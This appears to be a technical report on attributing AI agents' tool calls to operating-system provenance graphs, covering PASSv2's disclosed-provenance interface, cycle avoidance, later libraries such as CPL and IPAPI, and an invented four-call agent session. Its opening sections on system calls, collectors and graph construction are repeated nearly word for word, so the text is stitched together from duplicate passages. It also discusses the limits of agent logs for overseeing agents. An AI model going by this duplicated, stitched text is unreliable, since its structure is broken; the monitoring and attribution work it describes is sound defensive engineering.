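# Linking AI agents' tool calls to operating-system provenance graphs

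## What system-call graphs and agent logs each record

Provenance is the record of which program produced a piece of data and from which inputs. An operating system can collect this record automatically by tracking which process (a running program) reads, writes or deletes which file. The result is a graph whose edges show that one thing depended on another. AI agents that edit files and run commands for a user leave a different kind of record, a log of the actions that a language model requested and the results that came back.

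An operating-system provenance graph and an agent's log can describe the same session but record different parts of it. The graph can show that process 4121 rewrote a configuration file without showing the request that led to it, while the log can show a request to run the tests but not the change to the file. To find out which of the agent's actions broke something, someone has to link the two records with a cross-layer edge and have a good reason for drawing it. Researchers were already working on this problem for scientific workflows and web browsers in 2009.

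### From system calls to a graph

A program can open or change a file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. It does this with a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Programmers seldom write system calls directly. They call functions in the C library, which often do little more than copy the arguments into the right registers and hand over to the kernel. Whether a program is written in Python, C or shell script, nearly all its file operations go through system calls, which makes system calls a good place to monitor them.

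The discussion below mostly involves five system calls. `fork` duplicates the calling process. The Linux man page *fork(2)* calls the original the parent and the copy the child, and the child gets its own process ID (PID). `exec` replaces the program running in a process but keeps the PID. `read` and `write` move bytes between a process and an open file. `unlink` removes a file's name from its directory, which is how programs delete files. When someone types `make test` into a shell, the shell forks, the child execs `make`, and `make` starts more processes for the commands it has to run.

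A provenance collector turns this stream of calls into a graph. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (2009), by Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues, describes PASSv2, a collector they built at Harvard. One component intercepts the system calls and another translates them into records. If process P reads file A, the collector records P → A, meaning that P depends on A. A write gives an edge from the file to the process, because the file's new content depends on the process that wrote it, and a fork gives an edge from the child to the parent. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, labels these edges Used, WasGeneratedBy and WasTriggeredBy. In its example graph of an Apache web server answering a single request, Used edges lead to the web page and the C library, and a chain of WasTriggeredBy edges leads back to the shell that started the server. An investigator can follow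 such edges backward from a damaged file to look for the cause, or forward from a suspicious process to see what it touched.

`exec` and `unlink` fit this scheme less neatly. `exec` replaces the program but keeps the process, so *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a collector for machines that run AI agents, adds an edge between the old program image and the new one. Deleting a file moves no data, so a data-flow graph has no obvious edge for it, although a user who loses a file will want the deletion recorded. Agent-Warden tracks renames but not deletions. It also draws the read arrow from the file to the process, in the direction the data flows, which is the reverse of the PASSv2 convention. Anyone comparing two of these graphs should check which way the arrows point.

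If a process reads config.yaml and writes it back, a graph with only one node for each process and file shows the two depending on each other, which makes the file its own ancestor. Collectors avoid this by giving each version of a file its own node. CamFlow, which captures events inside the Linux kernel, versions all its objects this way, so each node represents one state of a process or file and the graph has no cycles.

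In practice, none of this is standardised. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) ran the same small programs under three collectors (SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow) and compared the graphs. When a program opened one file, SPADE added one node and OPUS added four. All three recorded `unlink`, but OPUS in its default configuration recorded no reads or writes. SPADE also mishandled `vfork`, a variant of `fork` in which the parent waits for the child. The Linux audit log reports a call when it finishes, so the child's own calls reached SPADE before the `vfork` that created it, and the child appeared in the graph with no parent. A graph that is missing a parent edge looks exactly like a graph of two unrelated processes. These are old versions of the software, and the specific bugs may have been fixed.

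## What system-call graphs and agent logs each record

In computing, provenance is the record of which program produced a piece of data and from which inputs. An operating system can collect this record automatically by logging which process (a running program) reads, writes or deletes which file. These events form a graph whose edges represent dependencies. AI agents that edit files and run commands for a user leave a different record, a log of the actions that a language model requested and the results that came back.

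An operating-system provenance graph and an agent's log can describe the same session but record different parts of it. The graph may record that process 4121 rewrote a configuration file but not the request behind it, while the agent's log may record a request to run the tests without mentioning the file. When something breaks, finding out which of the agent's actions caused it requires linking the two records with a cross-layer edge and justifying that link. Researchers were already working on this for scientific workflows and web browsers in 2009, long before anyone needed it for language models.

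### From system calls to a graph

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open or change a file. It does this with a system call, which *syscalls(2)* in the Linux man-pages describes as the basic interface between an application and the kernel. Programmers seldom write system calls directly. They call a function in the C library, which often does little more than copy the arguments into the right registers and hand over to the kernel. Nearly all file operations therefore go through system calls, whether the program is written in Python, C or shell script, which makes system calls a good place to monitor file activity.

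The discussion below mainly involves five system calls. `fork` duplicates the calling process. The Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* calls the original the parent and the copy the child, and the child gets its own process ID (PID). `exec` replaces the program running in a process but keeps the PID. `read` and `write` move bytes between a process and an open file. `unlink` removes a file's name from its directory, which is how programs delete files. When someone types `make test` into a shell, the shell forks, the child execs `make`, and `make` starts more processes to run its commands.

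A provenance collector turns this stream of calls into a graph. Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues built one such collector, PASSv2, at Harvard and described it in *Layering in Provenance Systems* (2009). One component intercepts the system calls and another translates them into records. If process P reads file A, the record is P → A, meaning P depends on A. A write creates an edge from the file to the process, because the file's new content depends on the process that wrote it. A fork creates an edge from the child process to its parent.

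*SoK*, a 2023 survey by Inam, Chen and colleagues, labels these edges Used, WasGeneratedBy and WasTriggeredBy. In its example graph of an Apache web server answering a single request, Used edges lead to the web page and the C library, and a chain of WasTriggeredBy edges leads back to the shell that started the server. An investigator can follow these edges backward from a damaged file to look for the cause, or forward from a suspicious process to see what it touched.

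`exec` and `unlink` fit this scheme less neatly. `exec` keeps the same process but replaces its program, so *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a collector for machines that run AI agents, adds an edge between the old program image and the new one. Deletion moves no data, so a data-flow graph has no obvious edge for it, even though a user who has lost a file will want a record of the deletion. Agent-Warden tracks renames but not deletions. It also draws the arrow for a read from the file to the process, in the direction the data flows, while PASSv2 draws it the other way, so comparing two of these graphs requires first checking which way their arrows point.

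If a process reads config.yaml and writes it back, a graph with only one node for each shows them depending on each other, which makes the file its own ancestor. Collectors avoid this by giving each version of a file its own node. CamFlow, which captures events inside the Linux kernel, also versions processes, so each node represents one state of an object and the graph has no cycles.

Collectors differ widely in the detail they record. In *ProvMark*, Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019) ran the same small programs under SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow and compared the graphs. For the opening of one file, SPADE added one node and OPUS added four. All three recorded `unlink`, but OPUS in its default configuration recorded no reads or writes. SPADE also failed to link processes created by `vfork`, a variant of `fork` in which the parent waits for the child. The Linux audit log reports a call when it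 finishes, so SPADE received the child's own calls before the `vfork` that created it, and the child appeared in the graph with no parent. These are old versions of the software, and the bugs may since have been fixed. Still, a reader can't distinguish a graph with a missing parent edge from a graph of two unrelated processes.

Even a perfect stream of system calls doesn't show what a process does between a read and a write. As Inam and colleagues explain, the collector must therefore treat each output as dependent on every earlier input. This works for a short-lived compiler, but when a program handles many unrelated jobs over a day, the last file it writes appears to depend on everything it has read that day. This problem is called dependency explosion, and an AI agent is close to a worst case for it.

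### Observed and disclosed provenance

The obvious remedy is to let the program report what it was doing. In *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (2006), Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues named the two ways of getting provenance. Observed provenance is what a system derives by watching events from outside. Disclosed provenance is what users or applications give the system, such as a comment typed by hand or a workflow engine's account of its own steps.

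Observation requires no effort from the user and covers every program on the machine, including those not written to record provenance. But it records file writes, while scientists think in terms of experiments, and Braun and colleagues regarded automatically constructing that higher-level view as an open research problem. Disclosure can provide this view, but only while people use tools that disclose. Their example is GenePattern, an analysis environment for biologists, which can record exactly which analysis turned the input into the output. If a researcher edits the input file in another program, GenePattern has no record of the change, and two runs that look identical in its history can give different results.

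Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues describe a Python script that read a whole directory of XML files to decide which ones to plot. PASSv2 recorded the reads correctly, but its graph showed the plot depending on every file, which was useless to the researchers. A wrapper inside Python could record which files the script actually used for the plot, but not where those files had come from. With both records in one store, a query could return the right files and their history. PASSv2 provided the Disclosed Provenance API for this purpose, which lets a program pass its own records to the collector.

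The line between observed and disclosed provenance is somewhat blurry, as Braun and colleagues admitted, because a workflow engine in a sense observes the workflow it runs. Similarly, the software that writes an agent's log observes the agent's tool calls. From the operating system's side, though, the log is a program's account of itself, so it counts as disclosed provenance.

### Agent frameworks, tool calls and tool servers

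*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical agent into a language model, a component that executes tools, and a control loop. The program that contains the tool executor and the control loop is called the agent framework. The model only produces output and cannot access files itself, so it acts by outputting tool calls, which are requests to run a named tool with given arguments. Each call has an ID so that the framework can match the result to the request. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one session.

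The provenance graph depends heavily on where the tool runs. A file-editing tool is often a function inside the framework, in which case the kernel records all of its edits as writes by the framework's own process. A shell tool starts a new process, which may start many more.

A tool can also live in a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The framework's client sends a `tools/list` request to discover what a server offers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP's local arrangement, the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages, one per line, over the server's standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). In the other standard arrangement, the client sends each message as an HTTP request to an endpoint. A server reached over HTTP may have been running before the framework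 started, in which case no chain of forks connects the two. A server that the framework launched is only slightly easier to trace. Its ancestry leads to the framework, but if the same process answers fifty tool calls, its ancestry can't be used to distinguish them.

### What is missing from each

A system-call graph contains no tool calls or instructions. Bao and colleagues point out that a whole agent session is one node at the system level. Every prompt, change of plan and edit made inside the framework is reduced to a single PID. *AgentSight* (2025), an early tool for watching agents from the kernel, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what the agent intended and what the machine did.

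The agent log records only what happens inside the agent framework. To test this, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a prepared task in which a script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. They recorded the run with Langfuse, a platform that collects traces from instrumented applications, and with their kernel collector.

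| What happened in the run | Langfuse | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and model calls | Recorded | Out of scope |
| Processes starting other processes | Not recorded | Recorded |
| File reads, writes and renames | Not recorded | Recorded |
| The path through the file to the monitoring script | Not reconstructed | Reconstructed |

Agent-Warden reproduced the expected chain in all 120 runs, across two machines and two versions of the collector. The researchers wrote the task, knew the correct graph in advance and checked the results by hand, so the runs show only that the mechanism works on one chain of events. They don't show how often it would fail on an agent choosing its own actions. Langfuse can follow work across programs that pass along its trace context, but the monitoring script did not do so. Agent developers cannot instrument every script on a machine, especially scripts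 the model writes while it works.

The kernel record is also incomplete. Agent-Warden misses file access through memory mapping and io_uring, a newer Linux interface for batching input and output. Its file labels last only as long as the kernel keeps the file's entry in memory.

A second, less obvious weakness of the agent log is that it records what the model requested and what the tool returned, but people read it as a list of things that happened. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a shell command's presence in a trace does not prove that the process ever ran. The result field can also omit side effects. A test run can report "all tests passed" even if one of the tests deleted a database. *Soei* (2026), a paper on observing coding agents, describes their session logs as vendor-specific and incomplete, in formats that change without notice.

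Wong and Chen warn against matching system-call graphs to agent logs by time. A false attribution blames one agent for what another did, which can do more damage than leaving the action unattributed.

### A session with four tool calls

The session is invented but contains nothing unusual. An agent framework runs as PID 4100, and the model makes four tool calls. Times are in seconds from the start of the session.

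| Call | Request | Where the tool ran | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit config.yaml | Inside the framework, PID 4100 | 10.00–10.40 |
| B | Run `make test` | In a shell, PID 4120 | 10.10–18.00 |
| C | Read a file | Inside the framework, PID 4100 | 24.90–25.10 |
| D | Commit the changes | In a tool server, PID 3900, which started before the session | 30.00–30.50 |

The PIDs are there for the reader's benefit. A framework need not write them to its log. Meanwhile the kernel produced these records:

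| Time | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10.20 | 4100 | Writes config.yaml |
| 10.25 | 4121, a child of 4120 | Reads config.yaml |
| 10.30 | 4121 | Rewrites config.yaml |
| 25.00 | 4130, a background child of 4120 | Deletes cache.db |
| 30.20 | 3900 | Writes .git/index, where Git keeps its list of files to commit |

Both writes to config.yaml happened during call A, a request to edit that file, and also during call B. Process 4121 read the file 0.05 seconds after the framework wrote it, so the version it wrote may well contain some of the framework's text. The deletion of cache.db came seven seconds after call B ended, when the only open call was C, a read request. A process that started before the session and has no ancestor in it changed the Git index.

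Somebody finds the wrong settings in config.yaml, a missing cache.db and a commit that nobody remembers approving. Which call caused each change?

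## PASSv2 and its interface for disclosed provenance

One simple approach is to keep both records and join them later on the names they share. If the agent's log contains a call that mentions config.yaml and the system graph contains a node for config.yaml, a join on the file name connects the two. This fails in the example session. Two processes wrote config.yaml, but only call A's arguments mention the file, so the join attributes both writes to call A. No call mentions cache.db, so the join returns nothing for it.

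Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues considered joining by name in 2009 and rejected it for more general reasons. The Second Provenance Challenge, an exercise in combining provenance from different research systems, had shown that agreeing on names was difficult even among systems working at the same level. It is harder across levels, because an object in one layer may have no name in the other. A scientist's data set can consist of hundreds of files, none of which stands for the whole set, and a browser session isn't a file. In an earlier report on the same system, *Layering in Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Barillari and colleagues (2008) made the similar point that putting two provenance graphs in one database does not connect them.

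In PASSv2, a program submits its provenance together with the data when it writes, so nobody has to reconstruct the link between them afterwards.

The main example in the 2009 paper involves Kepler, a workflow engine that runs a series of processing steps for scientists. Like GenePattern, it has no record of a change that someone else makes to an input file between two runs. The system-call graph shows that an input changed, but several inputs and outputs pass through Kepler, so it doesn't show whether the changed input went into the changed output. With Kepler's steps in the same graph, a query can follow the path from the output, through the steps, to the altered file. An agent framework that edits files inside its own process has the same problem as Kepler.

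### Six problems for a layered design

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues list six problems that a layered provenance system has to solve:

- Interface: a workflow engine may start a Python program, or the Python program may start the workflow engine. Each component therefore has to both send and accept provenance.
- Object identity: a browser session needs a representation in a system that only has files and processes, or no edge can point to it.
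- Consistency: the provenance on disk has to match the data on disk, even after a crash.
- Cycles: edges between layers can create loops that neither layer contains by itself.
- Query: users need to search for paths through the graph, which relational query languages handle awkwardly.
- Security: provenance and data may need different access rules. A public health report can rest on confidential patient files, while a classified report can come from a committee whose membership is public.

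The 2009 paper leaves access control to separate work. In the 2008 report, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues sketched three levels of permission for each ancestry edge. A user could know nothing about the edge, know only that it exists, or follow it to the object at the other end.

### Pnodes, records and bundles

PASSv2's answer to most of these problems is the Disclosed Provenance API (DPAPI), which uses three kinds of data.

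PASSv2 gives each object a unique ID, called a pnode number, when the object is created. A pnode number is similar to an inode number, which a Unix file system uses to identify a file independently of its name, but PASSv2 never reuses pnode numbers. If it did, a deleted file's history would be attached to the new file that received its number.

A provenance record has one attribute and one value, which is either plain, such as a name or a URL, or a cross-reference to another object. In Provenance Challenge's *PASS terminology*, a glossary the team posted in 2007, cross-references point to a specific version of an object. The glossary also separates identity information, such as a file's name, from ancestry information, which describes where the data came from. Most ancestry records are cross-references, but the URL a file was downloaded from is ancestry information stored as a plain value.

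A bundle is an array of object handles and records that a program sends as one unit. The records must be able to describe different objects because the provenance of a single write can involve several. If the data came through a shell pipeline, for example, its provenance includes several processes and the pipes between them.

### The six calls

| Call | What the program supplies | What PASSv2 returns or does |
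|---|---|---|
| `pass_read` | A file to read | Returns the data, the file's pnode number and the version read |
| `pass_write` | A file or other object, a data buffer and a bundle | Writes the data and its provenance together |
| `pass_freeze` | An object | Ends the current version, so that later changes belong to a new one |
| `pass_mkobj` | A request for a new object | Returns a file handle for an object that is not a file |
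| `pass_reviveobj` | A pnode number and version | Returns an object that an earlier `pass_mkobj` created |
| `pass_sync` | An object made with `pass_mkobj` | Saves its provenance to disk even if no file depends on it |

The version number from `pass_read` matters when several processes use the same file. In the example session, config.yaml changed twice within 0.1 seconds, so the filename alone would not show which contents a call read. The pnode number and version together identify those contents.

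A program can call `pass_write` with a bundle and no data, to describe an object or add an edge between two objects. When there is data, sending it with the bundle prevents the program from writing a file and then crashing before it discloses where the contents came from.

`pass_mkobj` solves the identity problem. In their talk slides, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues give the example of a browser that calls `pass_mkobj`, gets back a file handle for a tab, and then calls `pass_write` on that handle for each URL the user visits. A tool call could have its own object in the same way.

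The 2008 design supported only reading, writing, freezing and object creation. The team added `pass_reviveobj` while working on Firefox, which saves its sessions to disk and restores them after a restart. The restored browser has to add records to the same session object as before, and an agent framework would have to do the same when a user resumes an earlier session.

The last call, `pass_sync`, saves an object's provenance even if no file descends from the object. PASSv2 normally saves it only once a file does, so if a user visits two pages in a tab and downloads nothing, no record of the tab reaches the disk. The provenance of an agent's read-only tool calls could go unsaved in the same way. Call C read a file and wrote nothing, so the framework would have to call `pass_sync` to keep C's provenance unless a later record made some file depend on C.

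### The path of one pass_write

Suppose a browser saves a download by calling `pass_write` with a bundle that contains the file's URL. The browser makes the call through the libpass library, which passes it to the observer, a kernel component.

For ordinary programs, the observer turns system calls into provenance records. When the browser discloses a URL, the observer accepts that record and adds its own record that the file depends on the browser's process. Both records concern the same write to the same file, so they don't need to be matched by time or name. Even if the browser discloses the wrong URL, the observer still records the file's dependence on the browser's process. The 2008 design let applications switch off collection for some objects, but none of the six calls in the 2009 interface does this.

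The records then go to the analyzer, which removes duplicates and prevents cycles. Programs typically write in small blocks of around 4 KB, so writing one large file can produce hundreds of identical records.

The next component, the distributor, keeps records in memory for objects that aren't stored on disk, such as processes, pipes and browser sessions. When a stored file comes to depend on one of these objects, or a program calls `pass_sync`, the distributor picks a disk volume for the object and sends its records there.

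Lasagna, PASSv2's file system, writes the records to a log. Under a rule called write-ahead provenance, the provenance must reach the disk before the data it describes, so a crash can't leave data without provenance. A crash can still leave provenance for data that never reached the disk, which Lasagna detects using a checksum of the data stored in the log.

According to a 2008 report by Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, each write has a begin record, an end record and a checksum for every page of data. After a crash, the recovery program ignores any write without an end record and compares the remaining checksums with the file, starting from the most recent write. If a page doesn't match, the program still saves the provenance but flags the mismatch. If a write fails while the system is still running, Lasagna logs a cancel record, and recovery leaves that write's provenance out of the database.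 Otherwise, the graph could attribute a change to a tool call even though the change never reached the disk.

Finally, a background program called Waldo moves the records from the log to a database and indexes them. It waits until the kernel closes a log file, which the kernel does once the file reaches a set size or has been inactive for a set time. The newest records therefore reach the database after a delay. The first version of PASS wrote directly to the database, which made applications wait for the indexing.

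The same six calls also work over NFS, a protocol for using files on another machine. If the data and provenance don't fit in one network block, typically 64 KB, the client sends them as a transaction, so that the server can recognise leftover provenance if the client crashes halfway. However, two clients can open the same version of a file and both change it, which produces two different copies with the same version number. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues had seen no problems from this in their applications, but it would be more troublesome for two agents editing one shared file, where the version number is supposed to show which agent made each edit.

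### How new versions prevent cycles

The analyzer prevents cycles by creating new versions of files and processes. PASSv2 uses an algorithm called Cycle-Avoidance, described in *Causality-Based Versioning* (Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland, 2009). Creating a new version for every write would also prevent cycles, but with more overhead.

For each object, the analyzer keeps a table of its immediate ancestors and their versions. When a record arrives saying that X depends on version j of Y, the analyzer looks for Y in X's table:

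- If Y is missing, the analyzer starts a new version of X and adds Y to the table.
- If the table has version j of Y or a newer one, the record adds nothing and the analyzer discards it.
- If the table has an older version of Y, the analyzer starts a new version of X and updates the entry.

The analyzer has another rule for programs that repeatedly read and write their own output, such as the GNU linker. If the last ancestor of that version of Y is the current version of X, X is reading back its own data, so the analyzer drops the record.

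Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland give an example with two processes, P and Q, and two files, A and B. All four start at version 1, and each arrow points from an object to what it depends on.

| Step | Event | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P reads A | P2 → A1 |
| 2 | Q reads B | Q2 → B1 |
| 3 | P writes B | B2 → P2 |
| 4 | Q writes A | A2 → Q2 |
| 5 | P reads A | P3 → A2 |
| 6 | Q reads B | Q3 → B2 |

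If only the files had versions, the last four steps would form a loop: A2 depends on Q, which depends on B2, which depends on P, which depends on A2. Giving P and Q versions as well removes the loop, because A2 then depends on Q as it was before Q read P's output. The first version of PASS handled loops by merging all their nodes into one, which the team could not always do correctly. Even a correct merge is bad for attribution, because it puts both processes in the same node.

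Cycle-Avoidance looks only at an object's own table, so it sometimes creates unnecessary versions. Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland compared it with Graph-Finesse, which searches the whole dependency graph and creates a version only to prevent a cycle. On a workload that included a patch touching about 20,000 source files, Cycle-Avoidance added 27.9% to the running time, Graph-Finesse added 89.6%, and creating a version on every write added 61.3%. These runs also saved old file contents, so the percentages aren't comparable with the PASSv2 overheads below.

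Objects made with `pass_mkobj` go through the same analyzer, so the algorithm also covers cycles between layers. The algorithm doesn't prevent dependency explosion, though. For example, the login program reads the password file /etc/shadow to authenticate users, so on a system like this /etc/shadow ends up in the history of every process and file.

Versions help somewhat with long-running servers. Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland describe a database server that gets a new version when a client request arrives, so the database can be restored to its state just before a faulty client's request. The tool server in the example session, PID 3900, could similarly get a new version for each call it receives. But the version number would not identify the call, and overlapping calls would still be difficult to separate.

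### What Kepler, links and Python disclosed

The team connected three applications to PASSv2. Kepler was the easiest to connect because it already had an interface for recording events to a text file or a database. The team added PASSv2 as a third option. For each step in a workflow, their code calls `pass_mkobj` and records the step's name, type and parameters. When a step sends a result to other steps, the code calls `pass_write` to record that they depend on it.

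The existing events in Kepler's recording interface were enough to put its steps in the graph but not to connect them to files, because the interface had no events for reading or writing files. To add these cross-layer edges, the team had to modify the Kepler routines that open and close files and infer from them which files Kepler was using.

The second application was links, a text-based web browser that the team chose for its simple code. The modified browser represents each browsing session as an object and records every URL visited during the session. When the user downloads a file, the browser replaces its ordinary `write` with a `pass_write` that includes three records, which link the file to the session, give the file's URL, and identify the page the user was viewing when the download began. If the file later turns out to be malware, PASSv2's system-call records show where it spread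 and the browser's records show which site it came from. The records stay with the file when the user renames or copies it.

For Python, Muniswamy-Reddy et al. (2008) used a colleague's existing wrappers, which intercept calls to selected functions. They reported that connecting the wrappers to an early version of PASSv2 took about 24 hours. Each function call gets its own object, with edges to its arguments and result. Of the three applications, this is the closest to an agent's tool calls, where a framework also runs a named function with given arguments and gets a result.

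The Python wrappers also provide the best example of a question that needs both layers. A research group measuring heat in cracked metal upgraded its Python libraries and later found a bug in one routine. The wrong results were the output files that came from the new library and used the faulty routine. Finding them required both layers, because PASSv2 could identify only the library version and the wrappers could identify only the routine.

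These are demonstrations on chosen cases. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues don't measure how often such queries return a wrong or incomplete answer.

### An illustration: disclosing call A

PASSv2 predates AI agents, so the following example is invented. It shows how a framework might disclose call A, the edit to config.yaml, from this report's four-call session. The code is simplified pseudocode, and the attribute CALL_ID is made up.

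```
call = pass_mkobj()
pass_write(call, no data, [
    (call, TYPE,    "TOOL_CALL"),
    (call, NAME,    "edit_file"),
    (call, CALL_ID, "A") ])

file = open("config.yaml")
old_text, pnode, version = pass_read(file)
pass_write(call, no data, [
    (call, INPUT, pnode and version) ])

new_text = apply_edit(old_text)
pass_write(file, new_text, [
    (file, INPUT, call) ])
```

The first two statements create an object for the call and describe it. The framework then reads the file and records which version the call used. The last `pass_write` saves the new text and records its dependency on call A. The observer adds a dependency on process 4100. If config.yaml was at version 1 before the edit, the analyzer makes the new text version 2, and there is no cycle.

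When process 4121 reads and rewrites the file a moment later, PASSv2 records that version 3 depends on process 4121, which depends on version 2. A query about version 3 identifies 4121 as the writer and call A as an earlier influence. This is already much better than the join by name, which credited call A with both writes.

The query still won't return call B, which started the shell that led to 4121. The framework can create an object for call B but can't connect it directly to the shell, because none of the interface's six calls returns a handle for a process. One workaround is to save the shell command as a script, using a `pass_write` that names call B. When the shell reads the script, PASSv2 records that the shell depends on the script, which already depends on call B. The shell's child processes inherit this connection.

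The deletion of cache.db is a bigger problem. The system calls that PASSv2 intercepts include `fork`, `execve`, `read` and `write` but not `unlink`, so the graph would have no edge from process 4130 to the deletion. The versioning file system that Muniswamy-Reddy and Holland built on Lasagna does log deletions and keeps deleted files for recovery. However, the fields they list for a deletion include the directory, the file's name, and inode and version numbers, but not the process that deleted the file.

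### What it cost

Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues measured PASSv2 on five workloads, on a local disk and over NFS, and compared it with the ordinary ext3 file system and ordinary NFS.

| Workload | Extra time, local disk | Extra time, NFS | Extra space, with indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 15.6% | 11.0% (see below) | 18.4% |
| Postmark, a simulated mail server | 11.5% | 16.8% | 0.1% |
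| Applying a history of source-code patches | 23.1% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Blast, a protein search | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| A Kepler workflow | 1.4% | 2.5% | 14.2% |

The 11.0% for compiling Linux over NFS doesn't match the times printed beside it. An increase from 3,320 to 3,353 seconds is 1.0%, so either the percentage or one of the times is a misprint.

The patch workload was the slowest on the local disk because it creates and renames many temporary files. The provenance writes interrupted this work and made the hard drive move its head more often. The test machine had a Pentium 4 processor, 512 MB of memory and a 7,200 rpm disk. Solid-state drives have no head to move, so this slowdown would probably be smaller on a modern computer.

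Only the Kepler workload involved an application disclosing its own provenance. The other four ran unmodified programs, so their figures measure the overhead of observation. The paper gives no timings for the links browser or the Python wrappers. The 1.4% overhead for Kepler is weak evidence about how much disclosure slows a program, because the workflow spent most of its time computing and produced only 0.2 MB of provenance, including the records from system calls.

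An agent that makes a few hundred tool calls in a session would not disclose much data either, so the disclosure itself would probably add little overhead. Observing the programs that the agent starts could add more. A call to `make test`, for example, may compile a large project, and the overhead of observing that would be closer to the first row of the table.

### Where disclosure was difficult

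PASSv2 needs its own kernel modules and file system, according to the team's Provenance Challenge entry, *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems (PASS)*. Later designs, including the Core Provenance Library (CPL), Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) and CamFlow, differ in where disclosed records go and how far they are trusted. Even with a better collector, developers still have to change their applications to disclose provenance.

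Firefox was harder to modify than links. Its user-interface modules handle page loads and bookmarks, but separate modules write files, so information about which page the user was viewing has to pass through all the code in between. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues were still working on this when they published, and expected it to take significant re-engineering. An agent framework could have the same difficulty if its file-writing function never receives the ID of the tool call.

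The Python wrappers failed less visibly, because they intercepted function calls but not built-in operators such as addition. If a script added the results of two wrapped functions, the sum had no recorded connection to either result. Some library routines also rejected wrapped objects because their type checks were too strict. The team concluded that complete coverage would require modifying the Python interpreter, which they left for future work.

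Any layer that other programs run on, such as the interpreter or a tool server, has to offer the DPAPI to those programs, or they can't add their own provenance. In call D, the framework can create an object for the request to commit, but the tool server writes .git/index. If the server uses an ordinary `write`, PASSv2 connects the file to process 3900 but not to call D.

To make that connection, the framework could send the call object's pnode number and version along with the request. The server would reopen the object with `pass_reviveobj` and name it in a `pass_write` when updating the index. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues don't say whether one process may revive an object that another created. Even if this is allowed, the developers of each tool server would have to add this code.

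## Later disclosure interfaces and the trust placed in them

PASSv2's interface did what its developers wanted on small examples, but it was harder to use with StarFlow, a Python environment that identifies which parts of a scientist's analysis need rerunning after a change. Angelino, Braun and colleagues describe the problems they had connecting the two in *Provenance Integration Requires Reconciliation* (2011).

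StarFlow uses a program's source code and the programmer's annotations to predict which functions will produce which files. The team planned to send each predicted dependency to PASSv2. But the predictions included an output file, dat.out, that no function had written yet, so PASSv2 had no object for it. StarFlow also treated dat.out as a single file, while PASSv2 created a new version of it after every run.

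The team kept the predicted file and the real file as separate objects and joined them with a new kind of edge called "stands-for". When the program writes dat.out, StarFlow intercepts the write and searches back through the call stack (the chain of functions currently running) for a function annotated as creating the file. It then connects both that function and the predicted file to the real file.

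The arguments of a tool call are a kind of prediction too, since a request to edit config.yaml names the file before the edit happens, and the edit may fail. A graph can show a request that had no effect if it has separate objects for the requested file and the changed file. A framework could also search its call stack to find the tool call that caused a write, but this fails if the framework has handed the work to a background thread with its own stack.

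The second problem arose from the way text editors often save a file, by writing a temporary copy and moving it over the original. PASSv2 recorded these steps but not that the new file was a later version of the old one. Linking the two automatically would sometimes be wrong, for example when someone saves unrelated text over an old file named tmp. Angelino and colleagues therefore proposed a "version" edge that a program could disclose when it knew the files were related. The DPAPI could already carry both new kinds of edge, so its six calls didn't need to change.

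### Disclosure without a modified kernel

Few people will replace their operating system's kernel to get provenance, so Macko and Seltzer moved disclosure into an ordinary library. Programs in C, Java and Perl can use their Core Provenance Library (CPL), described in *A General-Purpose Provenance Library* (2012).

A program first calls `cpl_attach` to connect to a database. It creates objects with `cpl_create_object` and reports that data moved between them with `cpl_data_flow`. `cpl_control` records that one object influenced another without passing it data. Each object has a namespace, a name and a type, so a program can find it again without storing its ID. The DPAPI required programs to store the ID. Two programs that have never exchanged IDs can also refer to the same file, because `cpl_lookup_file` finds a file's object by name. The library prevents cycles with the same Cycle-Avoidance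 algorithm as PASSv2.

CPL was fairly easy to add to existing programs. Adding basic support to Kepler took less than an hour, and linking its steps to files took one or two more lines for each type of step that read or wrote them. For a database benchmark, the two researchers added or changed about 270 lines, out of 7,500 according to their talk slides, *Provenance in the Wild* (2012).

The drawback is that CPL has no observer. In the four-call session, the framework could disclose that call A read and wrote config.yaml. It could also create an object for process 4120 and use `cpl_control` to record that call B started it, which the DPAPI couldn't express directly. But `make` and its children don't load the library, so the database would have no record of process 4121 rewriting config.yaml 0.1 seconds later, and a query for the file's last writer would return call A instead.

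Unlike the DPAPI, CPL also requires a program to write data to the file and provenance to a database in separate steps. A crash between the two can leave a file without provenance, or provenance for a write that never happened.

In the slides, the response to concerns about missing records is that some provenance is better than none. That's reasonable for a scientist trying to remember how she made a chart, but less convincing for assigning blame, because in the example the missing record makes call A look responsible for another process's work.

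Carata, Sohan and colleagues, in *IPAPI* (2013), criticised both the DPAPI and CPL and designed a replacement, a C++ library. They named four situations that the older interfaces handled badly:

- Someone finds a wrong value in a file and wants the history of that value alone. IPAPI has a `map` function that links a provenance object to a range of positions within a file.
- A program receives another program's provenance but can't interpret the labels. IPAPI's query function accepts plug-ins that translate them.
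- Data moves between machines, while its provenance stays behind in a central database. IPAPI stores provenance in repositories alongside the data, similar to Git, with a tool for moving them together.
- A program already writes useful provenance to its log, and the developer has to disclose the same information again. IPAPI's plug-ins can read the existing output instead.

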